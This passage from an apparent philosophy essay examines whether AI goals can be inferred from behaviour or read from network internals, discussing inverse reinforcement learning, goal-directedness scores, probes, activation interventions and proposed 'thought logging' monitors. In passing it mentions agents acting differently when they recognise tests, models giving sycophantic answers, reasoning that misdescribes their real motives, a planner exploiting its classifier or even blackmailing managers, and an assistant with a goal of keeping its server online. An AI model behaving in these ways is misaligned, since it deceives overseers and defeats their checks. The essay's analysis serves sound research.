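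Rajcic and Søgaard could reply that a pattern spread across many neurons is not an *explicit* representation. But such a pattern can specify a destination even if no single neuron does, just as several digits together specify a telephone number. El-Gaby and colleagues do report that the neurons did not explicitly encode the mouse's progress along the overall sequence of rewards, but that finding is not about the place it was heading for. Their results therefore count against the inference.

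Even if the inference were right, it wouldn't support externalism. A mechanism that reaches a goal without representing it can still be entirely inside the agent, and an exact duplicate of the agent would have the same mechanism. If the neurons do represent platform 6, they may represent that platform, and not a matching one in another laboratory, because of the mouse's history in its own maze. So finding out whether agents represent their goals cannot settle whether those goals depend on the environment.

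A representation of platform 6 also may not represent what the mouse wants. The mouse presumably goes there for water, since it learns to go elsewhere when the water moves. Someone who could read these neurons perfectly might know the mouse's whole route without knowing that it was thirsty.

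## Inferring a goal from behaviour

We could find out whether that mouse was thirsty more easily by offering it a bowl of water. Researchers have turned this everyday way of discovering goals into mathematics. They usually express the goal as a utility or reward function, and they call the task of recovering it from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and produces behaviour. The method has three steps:

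1. Assume a model of the environment, which gives the results of each action.
2. For each candidate utility function, compute what an agent with that utility function would do.
3. Compare these predictions with what the agent actually does.

Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with cheese in cell 5. It always runs right. We can test two candidate utility functions, one that assigns 1 to reaching the cheese and one that assigns 1 to reaching cell 5.

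| Position of the cheese | Prediction of "reach the cheese" | Prediction of "reach the right-hand end" |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 5 | Right | Right |
| Cell 1 | Left | Right |

While the cheese stays in cell 5, we could watch a thousand runs without learning which goal the mouse has. We have to move the cheese, as researchers moved the coin in CoinRun.

Even then, an odd choice may come from a mistaken belief, as with the robot at the sticky door. A mouse that still runs to the right may want the cheese but not have noticed that we moved it, so we should let it smell the cheese before it runs.

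### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Real agents make mistakes, so a good method should not reject a goal because of one wrong turn. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, therefore score a utility function by how well it predicts an agent's behaviour. They assume that the agent acts as randomly as it could while still achieving a given average utility. For a single choice, the probability of action a in situation x is then:

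π_β(a | x) = exp(β E[U | a, x]) / Σ exp(β E[U | a′, x])

The sum is over all the available actions a′, and E[U | a, x] is the expected utility of action a. The number β describes how consistently the agent pursues U. If β is zero, it chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always takes the best action. The score uses whichever β predicts the agent best, and compares the prediction with random guessing among k actions:

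score = max over β of E[ln π_β(a | x) − ln(1/k)]

Here the average is over what the agent actually does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose the cheese is now equally likely to be at either end of the corridor, and the mouse can smell where it is. The mouse chooses once between the two directions, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

- If the mouse always turns towards the cheese, a very large β predicts every turn almost perfectly. The score is ln 1 − ln ½ = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.
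- If it turns towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, which gives that turn a probability of 0.8. The score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln ½, or about 0.19.
- If it turns at random, no β does better than guessing, and the score is 0.

A mouse that always turns right scores 0 for the cheese, since it turns towards the cheese only half the time, and 0.69 for the right-hand end. If the cheese had always been on the right, the same mouse would have scored 0.69 for both. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only in the situations where they measured it.

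A mouse that always turns away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for it, because the score measures the amount of evidence that the mouse's turns depend on the cheese, whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could give negative scores to agents that do worse than chance.

### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard criticise this measure with variations on the mouse example. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese. In another, a stone replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up there whichever way it goes.

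The measure gives the right result in all three cases. In the empty grid and the black hole, every action has the same expected utility, so the formula gives every action the same probability whatever β is, and the score is 0. A stone can do only one thing, so its score is ln 1 − ln 1, which is also 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MacDermott and colleagues have proved that an agent scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect, and that this may resolve the stone case. But they object that 0 is also the highest possible score in an empty grid, so all behaviours there are "equally goal-directed" towards cheese. That is true only in the sense that none of them is goal-directed towards cheese at all.

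An agent that scores 0 may still have a goal. A hungry mouse that sniffs every corner of an empty grid is presumably looking for food, like the cat waiting at an empty mousehole, but it scores 0 for getting cheese because its search cannot succeed. We could get better evidence by putting it in several grids, some with cheese. MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

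Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that smell the same cheese and watch each other while deciding where to go. In their diagram, each mouse's decision affects the other's. This creates a loop, which the measure doesn't allow. We can remove the loop by dividing the decisions into moments, since a mouse can respond only to what the other has already done. We can then treat one mouse as part of the other's environment.

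This is not enough if the mice try to outwit each other. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. Game theory provides ways to analyse such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem for anyone measuring the goals of interacting AI systems, but it does not show that the mice lack definite goals.

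A strong objection to inferring a goal from behaviour is that the same behaviour can fit both broad and specific goals. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a certain margin, or to win within an hour. If she wins easily in forty minutes, all these goals fit what she did. We can always add another condition to produce another candidate goal, and it is unclear where to stop.

One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates this problem. An agent crossed a small grid to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. The researchers enlarged the region from one square to four and computed the best policy for each size. As the region grew, the policy's score for the true goal fell, because reaching a larger region is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But when they searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest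 part of the region, so it looked as if the agent wanted only those squares.

They also prove a result that bears on whether the mouse wants cheese or an end to its hunger. Suppose the mouse's turns affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese. If we allow any utility function over each outcome, the score for cheese must be at least as high as the score for hunger, so the measure could never favour hunger in that environment. We would need a different environment, for example one with bread at one end and cheese that does not satisfy hunger at the other.

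### Unable or unwilling?

An agent may also fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from willingness by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

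Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. In this invented example, random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the agent's abilities would give 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its score is 2/3. An agent that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

Everitt and colleagues estimated language models' ability by giving them each part of a task separately. In one part, a model had to find the height of a single block and could take any number of measurements, each with a random error of about 10%. The researchers recorded the errors in its final estimates and simulated how tall a tower it would build if it made errors of the same size in the full task. They then compared the simulated height with that of the tower the model actually built.

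The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they were still well short of what it could do. The researchers also ruled out the length of the conversation as the main explanation, since the Gemini models generally did better when led through the same steps one at a time. These models are now old, so the method will probably stay of interest longer than the scores.

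The researchers choose the goal and put it in the prompt, so the method does not discover what a model is after. Everitt and colleagues note that companies may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal effectively. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this approach could also handle the stone and the black hole, but it seems to do worse there than the maximum-entropy score. A stone's best possible result is the same as its random result, so the formula gives 0/0.

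### Many rewards for one policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, recognised that behaviour in one environment usually fits infinitely many reward functions. They gave an exact condition for a reward function to fit. In the corridor, let R(x) be the reward for being in cell x, and let V(x) be the total value of starting there and always trying to step right:

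V(x) = R(x) + γV(next cell)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Always stepping right is optimal if and only if, from every cell, stepping right leads to a cell with at least as high a value as stepping left does. If γ is 0.9 and the mouse stays put when it walks into an end wall, all of these reward functions meet the condition:

| Rewards in cells 1 to 5 | What the mouse would be after |
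|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | The right-hand end |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Being as far right as possible |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Either end, but the right-hand end more |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Nothing in particular |

In the third row, a mouse in cell 1 could stay there and collect rewards worth 5 in total, but going to cell 5 is worth about 7.1. So even a mouse that likes the left-hand end would always leave it.

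In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish ambiguities that experiments can remove from those they cannot. No experiment can separate reward functions that differ only in scale or by a constant, but Amin and Singh regard these as the same incentives in different units. An indifferent agent is a harder case because it might do anything, including behave exactly like a mouse that wants cheese.

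We can settle the other cases by changing the environment. If we put a wall between cells 3 and 4 and start the mouse in cell 3, a mouse that likes the left-hand end will now go there. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that most earlier work used behaviour from a single fixed environment, where this sort of test is impossible.

Amin and Singh prove that a few well-chosen environments are enough if the experimenter can connect the cells in any way. The experimenter first pairs up the cells and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the candidates for the best cell, and a similar procedure finds the worst. For every other cell, the agent then either stays there or takes a gamble that sends it to the worst cell with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. Adjusting α until the agent is indifferent gives the cell's reward on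 a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test all the cells at once, so for d cells and an error of at most ε, the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε). For our five cells and an error of 0.01, about a dozen would be enough.

Real experimenters have less freedom than the theorem assumes. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only add or remove walls in a 10 × 10 grid, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Even the best method that used a single maze typically misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5. The theorem also requires an agent that understands each new environment, acts optimally in it and keeps the same reward function throughout. An agent that recognised the tests might behave differently in them. Arghal and colleagues also warn that as an AI system becomes more capable, its success becomes weaker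 evidence about its aims, since behaving well may serve other aims.

The experimenter also chooses the list of possible situations to which rewards can be assigned. If the list specifies only which cell the mouse is in, no experiment can show that it wants cheese. We can add the position of the cheese, but then we have to decide whether yellow plastic in its place counts as a different situation. If the mouse cannot tell real cheese from a perfect imitation, it will make the same choices with either, so its choices cannot reveal a preference for real cheese.

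### When we know the goal but not the beliefs

An agent's behaviour in new surroundings can be unpredictable even if we know its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much we can infer from past behaviour about agents that act on a model of the world. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. We know that its goal is for patients to recover and that it has learned exactly how well both treatments work on its usual patients. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which can be at one of two levels.

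Two in five of these patients have blood pressure at level 1. All of them recover on treatment B, but only half recover on A. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that brings everyone to level 1. It is tempting to predict that the AI will choose B. But the other three in five patients have never been at level 1, and the AI could believe anything about how they would respond there. Its past behaviour is consistent with these beliefs about recovery at level 1:

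treatment A: between 0.2 and 0.8

treatment B: between 0.4 and 1

So B's advantage could be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and we cannot rule out either choice. If nine in ten of the usual patients had been at level 1, with the same recovery rates, the ranges would be 0.45 to 0.55 for A and 0.9 to 1 for B. We could then be sure the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that for changes of this kind, which fix some variable at a known value, we can rule out an action exactly when its highest possible value is lower than another action's lowest.

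Behaviour in several environments narrows the ranges. But if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, no amount of past behaviour can rule out any action. The same holds if the AI has adopted some proxy for recovery and we know nothing about how the two are related.

These are limits on what an observer can know, and they do not support externalism. Two AIs that have behaved alike so far but will make different choices for the new patients must differ in their models of the world, so they are not duplicates. (Bellot and colleagues treat these models as mathematical descriptions that fit the behaviour, without claiming that a network stores anything in that form.)

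### From measurement to externalism

All these methods need an environment. MacDermott and colleagues cannot compute their score from behaviour alone, because they also need to know what other policies would have achieved in the same environment. The score can also change when the environment does. The mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 for cheese, but its score falls to 0 if we start putting cheese at both ends of the corridor. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the framework used to observe it, and that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents.

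But needing an environment to measure a goal doesn't show that the goal depends on the environment. We need water to find out whether a white powder is soluble, but two identical powders are equally soluble even if one stays in a dry jar. The mouse's score changes because moving the target reveals a disposition the mouse already had, as it does with the CoinRun agent.

The internalist can turn this into a general reply. What an agent does in any one environment depends on both its internal state and that environment. But a table listing what it would do in every possible environment depends only on its internal state, so duplicates have the same table. If an agent's goal is whatever utility function best fits its whole table, duplicates must have the same goal. Amin and Singh's definition of equivalent reward functions is similar in that it compares the policies that the functions make optimal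 in every environment.

An externalist can respond by asking which environments should count when we infer a goal. Suppose a mouse runs to whatever looks yellow, and white chalk looks yellow under the lamps in a certain laboratory. If we exclude the lamps as abnormal, "reach yellow things" fits the mouse's behaviour perfectly, and running to the chalk is a mistake. But a duplicate mouse might have lived under those lamps all its life. If each agent's usual surroundings determine which environments count, the two mice could have different goals.

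The internalist can keep every row of the table and say that both mice are after whatever looks yellow. Neither mouse can then be wrong about chalk, which seems too generous if the mouse sniffs the chalk and walks off. But the table also records how the mouse reacts to chalk, so the internalist can count the run as a mistake without asking where the mouse grew up. The dispositional reply seems to work well for mice.

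It works less well for the astronaut and her duplicate. They have the same table, but an externalist can still say that one wants to reach Venus and the other Tarn, because the table gives only the narrow content they share. An internalist who insists that the goal is the table itself is assuming what the two sides disagree about.

### The intentional stance

Several of these measures draw on Daniel Dennett's account of what it is to have a goal. We can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and ask which move would help. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, and held that a system has beliefs and goals to the extent that the strategy predicts its behaviour. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes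 food scarce. Describing bears this way helps us predict what they will do as the climate changes, whatever is happening in their brains.

On one view, a goal is a pattern in behaviour that an interpreter can find and use. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) take Dennett to mean that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Their measure compares two ways of producing policies at random. For example, the first might choose any policy, while the second chooses a reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy counts as goal-directed if the second way is much more likely to produce it. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because several interpretations can predict behaviour equally well.

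This exaggerates how much depends on the observer. Observers have to choose which outcomes to consider, and a bad choice can make the result worthless. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, any policy that never acts at random gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of performing its own actions. But once observers agree to ask about cheese, none of them can make a randomly moving mouse score 0.69. Dennett himself argued in 1991 that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list. "Towards the cheese every time except on runs 12 and 40" describes a hundred runs much more briefly than a list of every turn, and it is equally short for everyone. Two observers may still prefer different patterns if one wants a simpler rule and the other wants fewer exceptions.

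Dennett's account does not by itself make goals depend on the environment. Duplicates share any pattern of behaviour that includes what they would do elsewhere, as with the therapist's client. If the pattern included only what an agent does in its actual environment, the mouse's goal could change whenever we moved the cheese.

Dennett did accept a form of externalism, but for a different reason. In 1987 he described an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. Someone moves it to Panama, where it accepts the quarter-balboa, a local coin of the same size and weight. Accepting a quarter-balboa was a mistake in the United States, but it is what the machine should do once Panamanians have adopted it for their coins. Dennett thought that natural selection gives our mental states their content in a similar way. An interpreter who knew only the machine's dispositions could predict which coins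 it would accept in either country, but would have to ask the owner which ones it was supposed to accept.

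## Searching a network for its goal

We cannot work out from the drinks machine's dispositions which coins it is supposed to accept, and opening it up would not help, because its parts are the same in both countries. Many researchers hope to do better with neural networks, whose insides they can record completely. Rajcic and Søgaard searched inside some very simple networks and found no trace of a goal, which they took as evidence that networks do not directly encode their goals.

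### A thousand small networks

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to sort points drawn from two bell-shaped clouds, and the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. The networks were linear, so their outputs were weighted sums of their inputs, and the tasks were easy enough for every network to learn. They then used probes to predict, from the raw weights of each finished network, which task it had learned. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes did better than chance.

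They conclude that a goal has no "unique keys" in a network's weights, because many different sets of weights can achieve it. They allow that the probes might be at fault, but they suspect a deeper reason because both kinds failed.

Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies its input x by w₁ and the result by w₂, so its output is w₁w₂x. Its first task is to output 6x, and its second is to output −6x.

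| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output | Task |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6x | First |
| (−2, −3) | 6x | First |
| (2, −3) | −6x | Second |
| (−2, 3) | −6x | Second |

A linear probe computes aw₁ + bw₂ + c and chooses the first task if the result is positive. To get the first two networks right, it needs 2a + 3b + c > 0 and −2a − 3b + c > 0. Adding these gives c > 0. To get the other two right, it needs 2a − 3b + c < 0 and −2a + 3b + c < 0, which gives c < 0. So no linear probe can identify the task in all four networks, although the sign of w₁w₂ does.

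A nonlinear probe could easily learn to multiply two numbers, but larger networks are harder to read. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does, and ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. In a linear network, doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next also leaves the network's behavior unchanged. A general-purpose probe would have to learn that these changes don't matter from at most 1,000 examples.

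Rajcic and Søgaard could have made their networks easier to probe by first multiplying each network's layers together. They do not say how many layers there were, but if there was only one, the weights directly give the line that divides the points, so a probe should have succeeded unless similar lines solved both tasks.

In any case, the fact that many sets of weights can achieve one goal does not support externalism. It means that different internal states can go with the same goal:

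G(s₁) = G(s₂), where s₁ ≠ s₂

Internalists can accept this, since the internal state could still determine the goal. Externalism is true only if agents in the same internal state can have different goals. To test it with probes, we would need pairs like the two imagined CoinRun networks, which had identical weights but had been rewarded for different things. No probe could tell those networks apart, but an internalist would say that their goals were the same.

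### Reading a task from the weights

Other researchers, in a field called weight-space learning, train programs to read facts about a network from its weights. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) describes work that predicts undocumented properties of a network, including which dataset it learned from. Rajcic and Søgaard's probes had to answer a similar question. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) argues more generally that training leaves a structure in the weights that reflects how the network came about.

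Much of this work deals with the ordering problem. *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with noticing in 1990 that reordering hidden units leaves a network's function unchanged. It builds this fact into the program that reads the weights. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) separates questions about the weights themselves, such as whether w₁ is larger than w₂ in our example, from questions about the function they compute, such as whether the product of w₁ and w₂ is positive.

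Another approach is to send chosen inputs through the network and classify its responses, as *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) does with a single layer. One input, x = 1, separates our four networks, since each outputs either 6 or −6. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies when such responses, including those of hidden units, are enough to identify the function a network computes.

One good way to read a task from a network's weights is to run the network and see what it does. Looking inside a network is therefore less distinct from observing its behaviour than it first seems. Even a program that reads the network's function perfectly may not settle which goal the network has because, as with observed behaviour, one policy can fit several goals.

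Xu and Rivera trained probes on activations, with more success. They further trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems. Some copies received corrections on every token (a word or piece of a word), some on ten random tokens in each text, and some on only one. Xu and Rivera then trained a probe to identify from a copy's activations which kind of training the copy had received. The probe correctly ranked models trained on a different set of mathematics problems, placing the ten-token models between the other two kinds.

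They were interested in this difference because an agent with sparse rewards has to look further ahead, which they take as a sign of goal-directedness. But all the copies were learning to reproduce solutions to mathematics problems. The probe could detect how often training had corrected a model, but not what the model was after. So these results do not contradict Rajcic and Søgaard's, whose probes had to distinguish one goal from another.

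### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and activations together in their grid experiments. The model received each grid as text and had to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from completely open to maze-like.

The model did worse as the task got harder. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were the best available, compared with 78.7% on the largest. It never made a bad move in open grids, but only 66.6% of its moves were best in the most maze-like ones. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the layout and not just favoring one direction, such as right.

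The model behaved less consistently around useless keys. When there was no door for a key to open, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% were towards the key. In another set of grids, two equally short paths led to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up this key in 67.3% of runs, whereas an agent with no interest in keys would do so about half the time.

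A learned association between keys and progress in games may not be the only cause, because the prompt explained how keys work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door.

The researchers then trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations just before it began to write out its reasoning. On 11 × 11 grids, a nonlinear probe was right about 75.7% of squares and a linear one about only 39.1%. As with our two weights, a linear probe would have missed much of what was there. The nonlinear probe labelled the true goal square correctly 83–99% of the time, depending on grid size, and the agent's square 72–100% of the time. But it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its top prediction for either position was less than two steps off on average, even on the largest grids.

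Other probes were meant to read the model's distance from the goal and its plan, the latter by predicting its next ten moves all at once. The results changed after the model had written out its reasoning.

| What the probe had to read | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | About 75% right | About 60% right |
| Next move | 41.5% right | 66.5% right |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning |
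| Distance to the goal | Wrong by 3.2 steps on average | Wrong by 2.7 steps on average |

Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the general layout and towards the next move. They compare the plan results with random guessing, which would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time. But routes through a grid often continue in a straight line, so a probe that read only the next move and repeated it would also beat random guessing. We would need to compare the plan results with that probe's results before concluding that the model had planned five moves ahead.

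Of the model's moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been right on the map that the probe recovered. Some failures may therefore reflect a mistaken belief about where things are rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But of the moves that were wrong on the recovered map, between about 61% and 100% were right in the real grid, depending on the grid's size and walls. The model must often have had information that the probe missed, so we should be careful about treating the probe's map as the model's beliefs.

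### Knowing where the goal is and wanting to reach it

Even a perfect map would show only where the goal square is. A model prompted to avoid that square would have needed the same map, just as the mouse that cheese had once made sick needs to know where the cheese is to avoid it. The probe would presumably have worked equally well on that model.

The useless key raises the same problem. The model probably registered the key's position in most runs, including those where it walked past. If so, we could not use a probe for that position to predict in which runs the model would go and get the key.

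Chalmers distinguishes a proposition from the attitude a system takes to it. A system that represents an earthquake might believe that one has happened or have the goal of causing one. He notes that probes work for states like beliefs but do not obviously extend to goals. We can train a belief probe on examples in which we know the facts, such as where the pieces are on a board, but to train a goal probe we would need examples of systems whose goals we already knew.

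The dispute over externalism affects how we label networks to train the probe. We build a historical theory of goals into the probe if we label each network by what earned it rewards in training, and a dispositional theory if we label it by what it does when the coin moves. The probe's accuracy cannot show that we chose the right theory, because it only measures how well the probe reproduces our labels.

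### Changing the activations

A probe might read the position of the goal from activations that have no effect on where the network goes. Similarly, a doctor can tell how fast a heart is pumping by listening to its thump, but muffling the thump would not slow the blood. To test whether the activations affect the network's behaviour, researchers change them and see whether the behaviour changes too.

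Chalmers connects this with two ideas from theories of content. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, which probes detect. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it, which interventions test. He gives the example of a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. When they changed its activations from a pattern indicating a black piece on a certain square to one indicating a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece there.

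The best example involving a goal is an older study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). It examined one of the networks that had always found cheese near the top right of a maze in training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. The researchers used three distances in the maze, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes parted, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

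The researchers examined 128 channels about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze, and 11 of them had high values near the cheese. The researchers then ran the network on one maze while replacing the values in those 11 channels with values from a second maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, the network's preferred move where the routes split changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. So the channels influence the network mainly through the position of the cheese, although the 11% suggests that they carry some other information too.

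Mini and colleagues could also redirect the network by raising one of the 32,768 activations at that point. It often went to the part of the maze that matched the altered activation instead of to the real cheese. This did not always work, and it was hard to make the network visit squares far from the route to the top right. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so other mechanisms must also track the cheese.

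This kind of intervention can distinguish seeking from avoiding, which a probe cannot do. If the network had been avoiding cheese, raising the activation would have made it move away from the chosen place. The experiment is therefore evidence about the network's goal as well as about how it represents the maze.

It is less clear that Mini and colleagues found the wanting itself. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the difference while the network was running. This made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the difference did not make it more likely. They report that the subtraction often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese. Hiding the biscuit tin can stop a child from going to it, but doesn't make the child want biscuits less. The channels seem to hold the target's position, and the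 network's tendency to approach it may lie in how all the later layers respond.

The intervention also doesn't settle what the channels represent. If yellow plastic also activated them, we would have to decide whether they had misrepresented it as cheese or correctly indicated something yellow. Mini and colleagues found the channels and showed what they do, but to determine their content we would still need a theory like those philosophers have applied to frogs.

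Language models have proved harder to redirect. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-OSS-20B with activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was in a different place. The model's chosen move never changed in 456 attempts that replaced activations in a single layer, but it always changed when they replaced the activations in every layer at once. The second result shows that the activations matter, but replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is much like giving the model a different grid to read. The information that the probes found in a single layer may be a copy that the model does not use, or the model may use information stored in several layers.

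The evidence about plans is at a similar stage. Arghal and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models settled on later words before producing the ones in between, and others that report planning in networks trained by reinforcement learning. Their own 2026 probes suggest that GPT-OSS-20B contains some information about its coming moves, but the researchers did not test whether changing a plan inside the model would change its route.

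### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers has proposed a much more ambitious project called thought logging. A second system would monitor an AI system and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. If the AI system were playing chess, for example, the log might record its goal of winning, its estimate of an 80% chance of winning if it moved its queen to f8, and then its new goal of making that move. Ideally, the log would also record the system's reasons and the mechanisms responsible for each entry.

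No log of attitudes could be complete, because anyone who believes one thing also believes, in a sense, endless others that follow from it. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or most important. He expects the project to take decades.

Each existing method provides part of what is needed for a log. Probes detect only the propositions they were trained to detect, so they would miss a goal nobody had anticipated. Sparse autoencoders avoid this problem. They are networks that learn to re-describe another network's activations using a few active units from a very large set, and many of the units in the set turn out to correspond to recognisable topics. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, one such unit was active when the model was being sycophantic. But Chalmers points out that people can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the unit may indicate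 a character trait rather than a goal of flattering the user. Some models write out their reasoning, which sometimes includes their goals in plain English, but Chalmers cites evidence that this reasoning often misdescribes why the model gave its answer.

Externalism raises a further difficulty, because a log that depends only on a system's computations could not include goals that depend partly on the system's environment. Chalmers's first answer is to give the logging system facts about the environment as well, though he admits that it is not obvious in advance which facts to include. For the CoinRun network, they could be what earned it rewards in training, where it is now playing, or what its present owners use it for. Depending on the choice, the log might list the network's goal as the coin, the end of the level, or whatever its owners want. We therefore have to decide which kind of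 fact bears on the goal before adding facts can help.

Chalmers's second answer is to log only narrow content, which duplicates share. The log would record that a system wants the clear liquid found around here, rather than that it wants water. He thinks this would serve many of the purposes of a log. He also suggests combining the two answers, using environmental facts where they are available and narrow descriptions otherwise.

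The combination seems sensible for an AI system whose operators know where it is running. Suppose two copies of an assistant both have the narrow goal of keeping "this server" online. The same log entry would help us predict what either copy will do if its own server starts to fail. To know which company's server a copy is protecting, we have to look up where it is running, which is usually easy.

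### Is there an inner goal to find?

All these methods could fail for the simpler reason that the network may contain no separate goal. Belrose and Pope (2024) defend this view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they reply to the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against people, because most of the goals a system could have would lead it to scheme. In their view, this argument treats a goal as separate from the machinery that pursues it, so that one could change the goal without changing the machinery.

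Belrose and Pope call the belief in such underlying goals goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits suited to particular situations, and that talk of goals is a way of classifying the resulting behaviour. They first argue that a separate slot would be inefficient. Machinery that could serve any goal would need a lot of information irrelevant to the current one, and networks usually do better when training shapes the whole network for a task than when engineers assemble it from reusable parts.

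They also argue that an inner goal might not matter even if one existed. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation. A classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If N is very large, the system will tend to find plans that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It would be unlikely to find a cunning way to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital's managers, even though it would be natural to say that the system wants to avoid lawsuits.

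Finally, they apply their view to the frog. They think Fodor concluded that evolution could not select for catching flies in particular because he assumed that the frog must have a precise inner goal. If goals are patterns in behaviour, they can be as vague as the behaviour is. Evolution then only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

Their first argument shows that we should not assume a separate slot for the goal, but it does not show that training never produces one. Evolution shaped hearts and lungs together, yet they are distinct organs. The maze network is somewhere between a slot and a collection of habits. Researchers could give it a new destination by changing one activation, as we would expect if it had a slot. But several parts of the network tracked the cheese, and whether it pursued the cheese or the top right depended on the distances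 in the maze, as we would expect of a collection of habits.

We can also reduce a goal to something else in more than one way. Physicists reduced temperature to the motion of molecules, not to the readings on thermometers. Similarly, we might reduce a goal to the mechanism inside an agent that produces its behaviour, rather than to the behaviour itself. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* takes an approach of this kind, proposing interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one.

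The hospital example in fact shows why the mechanism can be worth knowing about. Suppose that one plan in a thousand is to clean all day without operating, and that the classifier always prefers such plans. The chance that at least one of them is among N plans is:

1 − 0.999ᴺ

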